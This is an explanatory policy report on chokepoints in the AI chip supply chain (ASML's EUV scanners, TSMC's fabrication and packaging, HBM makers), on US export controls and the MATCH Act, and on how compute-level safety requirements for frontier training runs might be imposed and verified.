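# Chokepoints in the AI chip supply chain and where safety requirements could be imposed

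## How an AI chip is made and what a guarantee about training would require

Companies train the most capable AI systems on AI accelerators, which are processors built for the arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units) and Google's TPUs (tensor processing units). A large training run uses thousands of these chips for weeks or months. Very few companies can make them. The Dutch firm ASML builds the machines that print the chips' finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates nearly all the processors, and SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make the memory. A stage of production is a chokepoint when it has so few suppliers, and substitutes would take so long to appear, that a rule imposed on those suppliers would cover nearly all output.

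Governments have so far used these chokepoints mainly to deny chips to rivals, most prominently through US export controls on China. Some researchers want to use the same chokepoints to make training safe. Denial works if the rival ends up without chips, but a safety requirement has to work on the chips that American and allied companies already own and will keep buying.

### The original case for governing AI through chips

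In *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Khan (2021) described a supply chain of more than 1,000 steps, with the United States and a few allies leading in almost every part. He advised these countries to withhold the machines, materials and software that China would need to make advanced chips itself, but to keep selling it finished chips for peaceful uses, with targeted controls on work such as military AI and surveillance. He argued that China's dependence on these imports would give the sellers influence over how it used the chips. Khan also claimed that control of production would let democracies ensure the safe development of AI, but the controls he proposed apply to Chinese buyers, not American developers.

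The US government soon went further than he had advised. In October 2022, the Department of Commerce imposed sweeping restrictions on exports of AI chips and related hardware to China, and it tightened them a year later, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2024).

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) made the broader argument, which also covers domestic developers. It compared computing power, or compute, with AI's other technical inputs, data and algorithms. People can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost. Chips are physical objects, which the paper says gives regulators several advantages: large clusters draw so much power that they are hard to hide, sellers can withhold chips from a buyer, officials can measure and verify quantities of compute, and only a few firms make the hardware. A government could therefore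 see who is training large systems, steer chips toward beneficial uses and enforce rules. The paper's 19 authors disagreed about which measures, if any, were desirable. They also listed risks and gaps, including threats to privacy, concentration of power, and specialised models that are dangerous but need little compute.

Later work has weakened parts of this case. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect advances in distributed training, which splits one run across several sites, to let many data centres act as one. A search for giant buildings would then miss much of the training, so they recommend tracking chips from the factory onward. The policy site rebuilding.tech cites extensive smuggling as evidence that buyers easily evade the export controls. Sellers can refuse to supply a named customer and still lose track of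 chips after a resale.

### From design to data centre

Nvidia's H100 went on sale in 2022, and newer accelerators are made in broadly the same way. Nvidia's engineers design the processor with electronic design automation software. American firms held 96% of the market for this software around 2021, according to Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*. Nvidia doesn't own a factory to make the processor. Google and Amazon also design accelerators, with help from outside chip firms. Epoch AI's *Methodology* names Broadcom as Google's long-running partner and Marvell and Alchip as Amazon's.

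The finished design goes to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. The H100's foundry is TSMC, which, according to the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, makes the processor at its Fab 18 in Tainan. TSMC builds up the circuit layer by layer on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, machines deposit a thin film on the wafer and coat it with a light-sensitive material. A lithography scanner then projects the layer's pattern onto the coating from a master plate called a photomask, and etching tools carve the pattern into the film. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and only ASML builds EUV scanners. Less demanding layers can use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, which has a longer wavelength.

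High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made in separate factories, consists of stacked memory chips placed close enough to the processor to supply data at the speed it needs. TSMC joins the memory and processor using an advanced packaging method called CoWoS (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate), which places them side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections into the space. According to SemiAnalysis' *AI Capacity Constraints*, the H100 has a processor die of 814 square millimetres with six positions for memory around it. In the most common version, five positions hold active stacks of 16 gigabytes each, for a total of 80 gigabytes, and the sixth holds a blank piece of silicon for support.

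Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta, many of them Taiwanese, mount the packaged accelerators on boards and build the boards into servers and racks with networking and cooling. Most racks go to hyperscalers (very large cloud or data-centre companies such as Google and Microsoft) or to neoclouds (smaller firms that specialise in renting out AI chips).

| Stage | Leading firms | Approximate time |
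|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon | Years |
| Wafer fabrication, with repeated lithography | TSMC, using ASML scanners | 14–20 weeks |
| Wafer testing and cutting into dies | TSMC and test contractors | 1–4 weeks |
| HBM, in parallel with the processor | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | More than 26 weeks |
| CoWoS packaging, final assembly and test | TSMC | About 8 weeks |
| Server and rack assembly | Foxconn, Quanta and others | Varies by product |

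The fabrication time is a range for advanced processes from the trade publication EMSNow, and the testing and packaging times come from Epoch AI. The memory figure comes from the market researcher TrendForce, which said in I-Connect007's *2024 HBM Supply Bit Growth Estimated to Reach 260%* that HBM takes over two quarters from wafer start to final packaging. The processor's own stages add up to between 23 and 32 weeks, before server assembly. ECIA, a trade association for electronic components, gives a wider range for semiconductors in general, from an average of 12 weeks to more than six months.

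Published lags look inconsistent because they are measured from different points in production. In Epoch AI's methodology, the finished wafer leaves the fab 10 weeks before the accelerator ships. Its *FAQ* uses 12 weeks for logic, and Epoch AI elsewhere uses 16. The shorter figures match the time that testing and packaging take. Most wafers would still be in the fab 16 weeks before shipment, based on the times in the table.

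Accelerators differ greatly in speed, so a count of chips is a poor measure of computing power. Epoch AI instead uses H100-equivalents, calculated by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit arithmetic speed by that of one H100. The unit leaves out memory and networking, which also affect how well a chip trains a model. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H100's 80, but it counts as one H100-equivalent because its peak arithmetic speed is the same.

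### What a compute-level guarantee would have to establish

A compute-level guarantee is an assurance that large training runs meet a stated safety requirement. It relies on controlling or monitoring chips rather than trusting the developer. It usually applies to frontier training runs, which use about as much computation as the largest runs of their time.

The mildest requirement is registration, under which a developer declares any training run above a certain size. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) describes two early rules of roughly this kind. The EU's AI Act places strict duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and President Biden's 2023 executive order told companies to report plans for training runs above 10²⁶. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Both rules depended on companies to measure and declare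 their own runs, so neither amounted to a compute-level guarantee. Either would have become one if officials could have checked the declarations against an independent record of where the chips were and how busy they were.

A stricter regime could require a developer to pass safety tests or obtain approval before starting a run. Sastry and colleagues discuss multiparty control, in which a risky run cannot start unless several parties consent. A government could also cap the size of runs, or require that it be possible to halt one already under way. Halting a run requires the most from the hardware, because someone must be able to act on chips inside a working data centre, perhaps against the owner's wishes.

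A cap is the easiest of these to put into numbers. An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. If a run achieves 40% of that, one chip performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days, so a run of 10²⁶ operations in that time needs about 29,000 chips. If a country with a million H100s agreed to stay below 10²⁶ and inspectors could account for 97% of the chip-hours over those 100 days, the remaining 3%, equivalent to 30,000 chips, would be enough for a forbidden run.

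Scher and Thiergart propose a method that follows this logic. Inspectors locate the chips, rule out facilities that could not support a large run, and then check the rest until the unexplained chip-hours are too few to have been used for a violation. Distributed training makes the second step risky, since several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could train a model together. Inspectors may therefore have to watch fairly small data centres.

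Bernabei and colleagues conclude that the main constraint on putting any of this into practice is political, not technological. Scher and Thiergart are more cautious. They find that most of the verification methods they survey need years of research first, although physical inspection can often substitute for missing technology. Their view fits the arithmetic better, because a check that works on 97% of chip-hours can still fail.

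### Four tasks for a supplier

Export controls mainly require suppliers to withhold their products. Suppliers would often have to do other things to meet safety requirements, and even a company that nobody can replace may be unable to see how its product is used.

TSMC's experience shows that a foundry's refusal to supply a customer can come too late. In 2025 TSMC made 12,682 products for 534 customers, according to its annual report, and third parties build those chips into a wide range of devices, according to Digital Watch's *TSMC struggles to block chip exports to China*. In October 2024 TSMC notified the American and Taiwanese authorities that one customer's chip might have gone to a restricted entity. The entity was Huawei, the Chinese technology company under US sanctions, which had obtained AI silicon from TSMC through intermediaries, according to Bloomberg Law's *TSMC Warns of Limits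 of Ability to Keep Its AI Chips* (2025). Refusing to supply that customer any further could not bring back the dies that had already left TSMC's factories. TSMC later wrote that its role "inherently limits its visibility" into downstream use. In January 2025 the Department of Commerce issued a Foundry Due Diligence Rule, which makes foundries check more carefully whom they are producing for.

Counting and reporting output is less drastic. SK Hynix, for example, could report how many memory stacks it ships and to whom. A government could combine these figures with TSMC's wafer and packaging records to cross-check the number of accelerators in the world. But SK Hynix cannot know whether a finished accelerator is used to train a frontier model or to answer customer queries.

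A designer could instead build in a hardware-enabled mechanism, a feature of the chip, its firmware or its enclosure that reports or limits what the chip does. One example is attestation, a cryptographically signed statement from a chip about its identity and the firmware or software it runs. Nvidia controls the design of its GPUs and could add such features, but that control does not by default let it see a customer's work. Its GPUs already offer a mode called confidential computing, which shields code and data from outsiders, including Nvidia once it has sold the chip.

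The last task is to make continued service conditional on following the rules. ASML's scanners need its spare parts, software and engineers for as long as they run, so ASML could withhold service from a factory that broke a rule. Its engineers can check whether a scanner prints accurately, but they cannot tell what someone will compute a year later on a processor made with it.

### Five questions for each stage

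Whether a safety requirement could usefully rest on a given stage depends on the answers to these questions.

1. What share of chips passes through it? This is the requirement's coverage, and the figure means little until one says whether it refers to new chips, to all chips in use or to the chips of frontier developers. A rule on TSMC could reach almost every new accelerator and none of those already running. The supplier's other business matters too. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon took over 90% of CoWoS capacity and HBM in 2025 but only about 12% of advanced logic production. A rule on packaging would thus touch little besides AI chips, while a rule on all advanced wafers would also burden makers of phones and PCs.
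2. How soon could a substitute appear? A large market share does not settle this. Japanese firms held 88% of the market for wafer handlers in Lin's data, but the technology is relatively simple and several other countries already make it. No second company makes EUV scanners.
3. Which of the four tasks can the supplier perform? If it can only refuse supply, a government gains a threat but learns nothing about whether developers are complying.
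4. How long until anyone feels the effect? If TSMC stopped starting H100 wafers tomorrow, finished chips would keep arriving for about half a year. A ban on new lithography machines would take longer to bite, since the installed ones would go on printing. Neither step would interrupt a run in progress.
5. Which government has authority over the supplier? Agreement among governments can be slow. Bernabei and colleagues recall that seven years passed between the first American proposals for international control of nuclear material, in 1946, and the speech by President Eisenhower that opened serious talks. The statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency took another three years to negotiate and one more to come into force.

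### How American law reaches foreign factories

The United States can act without a treaty by using its foreign direct product rule, which extends American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. Regulators specify the technology, software and equipment involved. If a foreign company makes a product directly from the specified technology, or in a plant whose major equipment derives from it, the product can fall under US jurisdiction even if it never enters the United States. The company then needs a licence from the Department of Commerce before it ships the product to a destination or buyer, or for a use, that the rule covers. Khan's brief listed controls on chips made abroad with controlled equipment or software among its options.

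The rule reaches far because advanced factories can hardly operate without American tools. By Lin's figures, the American companies Applied Materials and Lam Research account for 91% of one important class of deposition machine and 84% of one class of etching machine. TSMC acknowledges in its annual report for 2024 that it makes chips with equipment subject to export-control laws. It says a breach could lead to, among other things, the denial of permits and an inability to obtain critical chemicals. It also lists any expansion of the laws' extraterritorial reach as a business risk.

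US controls can reach Korean firms for the same reason. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks, worth about $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, according to Epoch AI. New US controls then effectively closed that market to it. A scanner built in the Netherlands can likewise come under US law if it depends on American technology or parts. The Dutch government has also imposed its own controls on ASML's EUV scanners and some of its DUV models, and Japan has imposed controls on its own equipment makers.

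Those national controls matter because the American rule does not remove the need for allies. *How to Win Friends and Choke China's Chip Supply* (War on the Rocks, 2023) noted that Washington introduced the October 2022 measures without any other country's support, and urged officials to align with other producer nations before foreign firms filled the gap. The Netherlands, Germany, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan still control key chokepoints, which limits what the United States can achieve alone, according to an analysis on The Republic of Agora (2025). Foreign firms also have a reason to replace American tools if compliance costs them enough business.

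Officials could in principle attach a safety condition to an export licence, so that a buyer abroad receives chips only if it registers its large training runs or accepts inspection. But export law governs shipments to foreign destinations and buyers. A company that trains a frontier model in Texas on chips lawfully imported from Taiwan needs no export licence, so a safety requirement on that run would need a basis in domestic law.

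## ASML and the machines that print chips

ASML is the only company that sells EUV scanners, so every factory that makes leading AI processors depends on it. Each scanner is roughly the size of a bus, and a WIRED article quoted by Lin put the price at $150 million. Most go to TSMC, Samsung and Intel. The Netherlands and the United States have used ASML's monopoly for years to hold back China's chip industry. Using it to make AI training safe would be much harder, because the factories that supply frontier developers already own their scanners and need only a few for AI chips.

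### How an EUV scanner makes and directs its light

Light of a shorter wavelength can print finer patterns. The standard formula for the finest pattern that a scanner can print in one exposure is:

smallest half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

The half-pitch is half the distance between the centres of neighbouring lines, and λ is the wavelength. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. The factor k₁ depends on the factory's process and cannot fall below 0.25. The best DUV scanners use 193-nanometre light and have a numerical aperture of 1.35, so the smallest half-pitch they could print is about 36 nanometres. A standard EUV scanner uses 13.5-nanometre light and has a numerical aperture of 0.33, so its limit is about 10 nanometres. Factories work somewhat above both limits.

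The EUV light comes from tin. ASML says on its website that a generator fires 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second into a vacuum chamber, at 70 metres a second. Each droplet is about 20 micrometres across, according to the online guide *Semiconductor Technology from A to Z*. A weak laser pulse flattens the droplet into a pancake, which gives the next pulse a larger target. The second, far stronger pulse heats the tin to several hundred thousand degrees and knocks up to 13 electrons off each atom, according to Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner*. This creates a plasma, a gas of charged particles, that emits light at 13.5 nanometres.

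A curved mirror collects this light and sends it into the rest of the scanner. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine keeps the light in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. One set of mirrors shapes the beam and directs it onto the photomask, a mirror carrying the pattern for one layer of the chip. A second set shrinks the reflected pattern to a quarter of its size and projects it onto the wafer. One exposure covers a field of at most 26 by 33 millimetres. The scanner then moves the wafer and prints the next field, repeating this until it has covered the whole wafer.

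Only about 5% of the laser energy leaves the source as usable EUV light. According to ASML figures in Laser Focus World's *The secret of EUV generation* (2017), the source had to deliver more than 200 watts to the scanner to put about 0.55 watts on the wafer, which means less than 0.3% of the light reached the wafer.

A brighter source shortens each exposure, so ASML has raised output mainly by raising the source's power. ASML's target in those years was 100 wafers an hour. A recent model, the NXE:3800E, processes 220, according to a conference abstract by the ASML engineer Hummler. ASML expects to reach about 330 by the end of the decade with a 1,000-watt source, according to TrendForce's *ASML Reportedly Demonstrates EUV Light Source That Could Lift Chip Output 50%* (2026).

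### Why ASML has no competitor in EUV

A competitor would have to master the light source, the mirrors and the positioning of the wafer, and make them work together around the clock in a factory. ASML itself relies on outside specialists for some of this. The German company Trumpf makes the laser system, including an amplifier that strengthens the pulses in several stages. Trumpf calls the amplifier one of a kind and claims that making EUV light without a laser would take particle accelerators the size of football pitches. Another German company, Carl Zeiss, supplies the mirrors, according to IO+'s *ASML's major chipmaking breakthrough boosts output 50%*. A competitor would need to win over these suppliers or reproduce their work.

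ASML's old Japanese rivals, Nikon and Canon, compete with it only in DUV, as Clingendael's *How AI Chips Became a Tool of Global Power* (2025) notes. In Lin's data from about 2021, Nikon had 9% of the market for immersion scanners, the most capable DUV machines, and ASML had the rest. These scanners hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which lets them reach a numerical aperture of 1.35.

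These dependencies also determine which governments have a say. The Netherlands has authority over ASML, and Germany over Zeiss and Trumpf. The United States can also claim authority, because ASML develops its EUV light source in San Diego and its machines contain American parts and software.

### What older machines can do instead

A factory without EUV scanners can still make fairly advanced chips by multiple patterning. It splits one dense layer into several sparser patterns and prints them with a DUV scanner, each offset from the last so that the lines interleave. Each extra pattern usually requires another round of coating, exposure and etching. By the formula above, a layer at the limit of EUV would take three or four DUV exposures.

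The extra steps slow production and add chances for error. VietTimes' *Mỹ chuẩn bị tung “đòn chí mạng”* explains that small misalignments accumulate and heavier use wears out the machines faster. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, makes Huawei's Ascend AI processors this way. Industry insiders put the yield, the share of usable chips on a wafer, at only about 40%, compared with the usual 80%, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*.

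Extra exposures and lower yields compound each other. If a critical layer takes three exposures instead of one, and only half as many chips on each wafer work, the factory makes six times as many exposures on that layer for every good chip. This is expensive but possible, particularly if a government is willing to pay. Multiple patterning also gets harder with each generation of chips. David Dai of the broker Bernstein told the Hindustan Times that China's chipmakers cannot shrink their circuits any further with the tools they have. Clingendael, however, mentions claims that SMIC has already made 5-nanometre-class circuits, which would put the limit further out than many people assumed.

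DUV is therefore a workable but poor substitute for EUV. A rule covering only EUV scanners would miss some AI chips, though few of those that American developers use.

### How few scanners AI chips need

Epoch AI estimates that the world's factories produced 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers for 2025's chips using 3- to 5-nanometre-class processes, the generations used to make current AI accelerators. About 12% of these wafers, or roughly 400,000, went into AI chips for Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon.

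Suppose each wafer needs 20 EUV exposures, one for each of its finest layers, and a scanner processes 160 wafers an hour for 80% of the hours in a year. The rate of 160 is lower than the newest model's 220 to allow for older, slower machines.

- Exposures needed: 400,000 × 20 = 8 million a year
- Exposures per scanner: 160 × 8,760 × 0.8 = about 1.12 million a year
- Scanners needed: 8 ÷ 1.12 = about 7

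The number of layers and the running time are assumptions, so it is worth seeing how much they matter.

| Wafers an hour | Share of hours running | EUV layers per wafer | Scanners needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 | 80% | 20 | 5 |
| 160 | 80% | 20 | 7 |
| 160 | 60% | 25 | 12 |
| 100 | 60% | 25 | 19 |

Even the last row, which combines ASML's target speed from 2017 with poor reliability, gives fewer than 20 machines. The calculation covers only the processors. Memory makers also use EUV for some layers of their chips, so the full requirement is higher.

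Under the same assumptions of 160 wafers an hour, 80% utilization and 20 layers per wafer, printing all 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers would have taken 57 to 62 scanners. That many must already be in use on these processes, and ASML has delivered hundreds of EUV scanners in total. If ASML never sold another one, TSMC could still print AI processors at the present rate, or several times as many if it gave them priority over phone chips. Packaging and memory would run short long before lithography did.

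Withholding new machines mainly limits who can build an advanced factory. It works against China because China has no EUV scanners in production. It would hardly constrain Nvidia or Google, whose chips are made by TSMC, which already has many of the scanners.

### From EUV controls to the MATCH Act

The Dutch government has kept ASML from selling EUV scanners to China since 2019. The United States imposed its broad controls in October 2022. The Netherlands and Japan followed in 2023, and the Dutch extended their controls to the most capable DUV machines.

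Chinese companies bought many of the tools that were still available to them. They accounted for about 15% of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40% in 2024, according to the Hindustan Times. The newspaper cites an estimate that Chinese factories now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. Most of the chips these factories print with DUV machines are unrelated to AI, but some are advanced processors.

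Members of Congress responded with the MATCH Act. Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced it in the House on 2 April 2026, and the Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). The committee worked from the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). Senators introduced a stricter version, the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026).

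Under both versions, American officials first list the Chinese factories that make advanced chips and the equipment that China cannot make for itself. They then press the allied governments whose companies supply such equipment to adopt matching controls. If an ally misses the deadline, the Department of Commerce extends American controls to that ally's exports. It can lift them once the ally adopts equivalent rules.

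| | House committee text | Senate text as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to act | 240 days | 150 days |
| Possible extension | Up to 60 days | Up to 90 days |
| Sales of listed tools to China | Licence required, with a presumption of refusal | Licence required, with a policy of refusal |
| Servicing tools in listed factories | Licence required | Licence required, with a policy of refusal |
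| Expiry | After five years | None |

The legal basis is an extended form of the foreign direct product rule. American officials could claim jurisdiction over a foreign machine if it has any American content, or if it contains chips presumably designed or made with American technology. Almost any modern machine would qualify. Officials could also act indirectly, by restricting what foreign companies may do with essential American components. Both texts exempt existing factories in China owned by companies from outside the countries of concern, such as the South Korean memory makers.

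The Senate text also has an unusually exact test for a substitute. A Chinese tool counts as comparable only if chipmakers outside China would be at least as willing to buy it as the market leader's product, given its cost, speed, reliability and precision. Chinese producers must also be able to meet 75% of the demand from the countries of concern. A safety rule would need a similar test, because chipmakers could avoid a requirement on ASML once they could buy an equally good scanner elsewhere.

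In early December 2026, the journalist Eastland reported in Business Standard that the last of the congressional leaders whose approval the MATCH Act needed had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act was close to becoming law. At the time of her report, though, negotiators had not released the final text and neither chamber had held its final vote.

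Eastland also reported that negotiators had softened the clause on servicing. ASML and other toolmakers would need American permission to service restricted machines, which earlier provisions would have banned them from doing. How much this helps ASML depends on how officials treat applications. The main servicing clause in the House committee text requires only a licence, but a later clause requires officials to certify each year that they review servicing applications under the same standard as exports, a presumption of refusal. If that clause survives, permission could be hard to get.

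### The objections from Europe and the replies

The Dutch government mainly objects to the US deciding what Dutch companies may export. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government told POLITICO the bill's reach over ASML's sales to China was unacceptable between partners. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, argues that the Netherlands should make such decisions itself, according to Omroep Brabant's *Wat is de Match Act en waarom maakt ASML zich zorgen*.

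Other European governments have backed him. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said allies should coordinate their controls rather than have them imposed, and that the EU's existing controls work. France's trade minister said the EU would respond if companies such as ASML suffered. tv3.lt reported both statements in *ES ragina JAV neriboti ASML įrangos eksporto į Kiniją*.

The bill could also put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, and the company expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The Hindustan Times argues that the damage would go beyond shareholders, because toolmakers use Chinese sales to help pay for the research that keeps them ahead. It adds that Chinese factories make about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and household electronics, and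 could not expand that production without new DUV machines.

The bill could also speed up China's efforts to replace foreign tools. Bernstein estimates that local suppliers' share of China's equipment market has risen from under a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter. Lithos Graphein, a pseudonymous lithography specialist, warns that a ban on servicing would probably push ASML's machines in China to a local company, Shanghai Aishengna. That company could hire ASML's former staff and take the scanners apart to learn from them.

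The bill's supporters reply that the present controls have gaps. In *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (2026), Baumgartner's office says the bill is meant to close them. American toolmakers already face restrictions that some foreign competitors do not, which the sponsors consider both unfair and ineffective, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*. On sovereignty, supporters can point out that the bill's process begins with diplomacy and that an ally can avoid American controls by adopting its own.

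That last reply is weak, because an ally that must adopt a rule within months or have Washington impose it has little freedom to refuse. The supporters' argument about the gaps is stronger, since Chinese purchases of DUV machines rose sharply after the earlier controls. But a ban on new sales would come after much of that buying, which is why servicing became so important in the negotiations.

The dispute also matters for safety rules. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*, the bill's biggest change is to shift authority from the executive branch to Congress. That would give an administration less room to offer the Dutch relief from these controls in return for help with a safety regime. The Dutch government might also reasonably suspect that a new American condition on ASML, even one about safety, was still meant to deny exports.

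### Could ASML carry a safety requirement?

The MATCH Act offers a model for attaching conditions to maintenance. Both texts define servicing broadly enough to include repair, calibration, software updates, training and remote troubleshooting. A government could license the same activities for a different purpose. For example, it could allow ASML to service a factory's scanners only if the factory reported its output of AI chips or refused to make accelerators that lacked an agreed hardware-enabled mechanism. Applied to TSMC, the condition could cover nearly all new AI accelerators.

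Enforcing it would be harder. If ASML stopped supplying spare parts and engineers to TSMC, the scanners would become less accurate and eventually stop working, though how quickly is uncertain. This would affect all of TSMC's customers, so the penalty would fall mostly on makers of phones, PCs and other products. A government might threaten to cut off support over a grave violation, but TSMC could doubt that it would do so over a missing report. The penalty also would not affect a developer that broke the rules using chips it already had.

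Checking usage logs would be less drastic. A scanner's control system has to track the wafers it exposes and the masks it uses, so ASML or an inspector could compare those records with the factory's declared output. A large undeclared production line would show up as unexplained exposures.

A small diversion would be very hard to detect. The forbidden run in the earlier example needed about 30,000 H100s. Roughly 63 H100 dies fit on a wafer, and at a yield of 80% about 50 of them work. Making all the chips would therefore take 600 wafers, or 12,000 exposures at 20 layers each. One scanner could do that in about four days. This is less than 0.02% of the exposures that the world's factories made on these processes in a year, so inspectors would need nearly perfect logs to notice it.

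ASML also could not tell from the logs what the chips were for. It does not design the circuits, and its scanners print whatever pattern is on the mask. Die size would help a little, because an H100 processor almost fills the largest field a scanner can expose and few phone chips come close. But some server processors and networking chips are also very large, and a designer can build a powerful accelerator from several smaller dies. Even if ASML could identify an accelerator, the chip might never be used to train a model. A scanner maker could at most help to check how many wafers a factory printed. Someone with access to the finished chips would have to find out how their owners used them.

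### The other equipment and materials

ASML is the best-known supplier of chipmaking equipment, but a factory needs many other machines, and a few American and Japanese companies dominate several of those markets. By Lin's figures, Applied Materials and two smaller American firms held 90% of the market for rapid thermal processing tools, which heat wafers at several points in production. Tokyo Electron had 60% of the market for one class of etching tool, and Lam Research had 36%. Tokyo Electron and Screen, both Japanese, supplied 96% of the machines that coat wafers with photoresist, the light-sensitive material, and develop it after exposure. Applied Materials and KLA, an American company best known for inspection equipment, led in another method of depositing thin films. Like ASML, these companies could withhold machines and service, but they would have the same difficulty telling AI chips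 from others.

Materials suppliers differ from ASML in two useful ways. Photoresist, which comes mainly from Japanese companies, is a consumable with a limited shelf life, so losing it would affect a factory much sooner than losing access to new machines. Japanese suppliers held 53% of the market for advanced photomasks in Lin's data, and American suppliers held 40%. Because photomasks carry the chip's pattern, a mask maker could in principle recognise an accelerator design that ASML would never see, and report that a factory had ordered masks for it. But the largest chipmakers, including TSMC, make many of their most advanced masks themselves, so an outside mask maker would often have nothing to report.

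## TSMC: making and packaging the processors

TSMC makes the processors for nearly every AI accelerator that American developers use, and it also joins most of them to their memory. It therefore handles most of them twice, first as one of several dozen dies on a wafer and later as part of a finished package. TSMC knows who ordered each wafer, how many dies worked and, where it does the packaging, how many accelerators it shipped, whereas ASML could at best help count wafers. Since January 2025, TSMC has also been legally required to look into what some of its customers are making. That requirement is meant to keep chips from China, but no existing rule comes closer to a safety requirement on a factory.

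### Why rival designers share one foundry

A foundry's customers design each chip for one manufacturing process. TSMC gives them the design rules for that process and a library of tested circuit blocks, which their engineers use to lay out the processor. To move a finished design to another foundry, they would have to redo much of the layout, order new photomasks and test the chip again, which usually takes more than a year.

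AI processors also suffer more than most chips from a mediocre process, because they are so large. In the simplest model, defects land on the wafer at random, and the share of dies without any is:

yield = e^(−D × A)

D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die. With 0.05 defects per square centimetre, 95% of phone-sized dies of 1 square centimetre and 67% of dies the size of an H100 have no defects. If the defects double, those shares fall to 90% and 44%. Designers can make some flawed dies usable by switching off the damaged part. Even so, a foundry with twice the defects is a far worse choice for Nvidia than for a phone maker.

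The four largest American designers of AI chips all use TSMC. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs use versions of its 5-nanometre-class process, as do Google's sixth-generation TPU and Amazon's Trainium2, according to Epoch AI. AMD's MI350 and Google's seventh-generation TPU use the newer 3-nanometre process. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has 90% of the world's capacity at 5 nanometres and below, with a range of 85% to 95%.

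### What Samsung, Intel and Arizona can offer

That range leaves 5% to 15% for everyone else, mostly Samsung and Intel. Samsung made Nvidia's 2020 generation of gaming GPUs, and in July 2025 it won a $16.5 billion contract to make AI chips for Tesla at a new factory in Texas. Intel started volume production on its most advanced process, 18A, in 2025, mainly for its own processors. Either could take on more AI work over several years, but at the end of 2025 TSMC still made all four designers' leading accelerators.

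A safety condition on TSMC alone would give chip designers a new reason to try its rivals, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States. Both countries would probably belong to any such scheme, so a government could reduce the problem by covering all three foundries from the start.

TSMC has also moved some production to Arizona, where its first factory began making 4-nanometre chips in volume in late 2024. The company originally planned to make 20,000 wafers a month there, or 240,000 a year. That would be about 7% of the 3.4 million wafers that Epoch AI's figures imply TSMC made on its 3- and 5-nanometre-class processes in 2025. TSMC has since raised its planned investment in Arizona to $165 billion, which would pay for more factories and two packaging plants.

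The 240,000 wafers would be more than half of what the four designers used for AI chips in 2025, but Arizona's customers also include phone makers. When Nvidia and TSMC presented the factory's first Blackwell wafer in October 2025, its dies still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. As long as that remains true, a count of processors at TSMC's packaging plants in Taiwan will include those from Arizona.

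### How Epoch AI traced chips back to wafers

TSMC doesn't publish how much of its advanced capacity goes into AI chips, so Epoch AI estimated the amount from chip sales. It started with its own estimates of how many accelerators each designer sold per quarter, based mostly on company revenue, and added chips made but not yet sold. Nvidia reportedly held about 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025, for example, and export controls had left it with another 600,000 to 700,000 unsold H20s, a weaker model for the Chinese market.

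The next step was to convert chips into wafers:

- logic wafers = chips ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)
- packaging wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

Packaging yield appears in both formulas because a failed package destroys the good die inside it. For memory, Epoch AI instead multiplied each chip's gigabytes by a price, since HBM comes in several generations that sell for different amounts.

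Epoch AI then estimated the world's total supply. For logic, it divided TSMC's reported revenue by an estimated price per wafer. TSMC took in $8.01 billion from 3-nanometre wafers in the last quarter of 2025. At $20,000 each, that is about 400,000 wafers, or 445,000 worldwide after allowing for other foundries. For packaging, Epoch AI drew a straight line between analysts' year-end figures for CoWoS capacity, which rose from about 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. For memory, it relied on Micron's statement that the market was worth $35 billion in 2025.

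Almost every number in this chain is uncertain, so Epoch AI used a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picked a random value for each price, yield and delay from its plausible range, calculated the result, and repeated this 10,000 times. Epoch AI published the median, with a range that contains 90% of the results.

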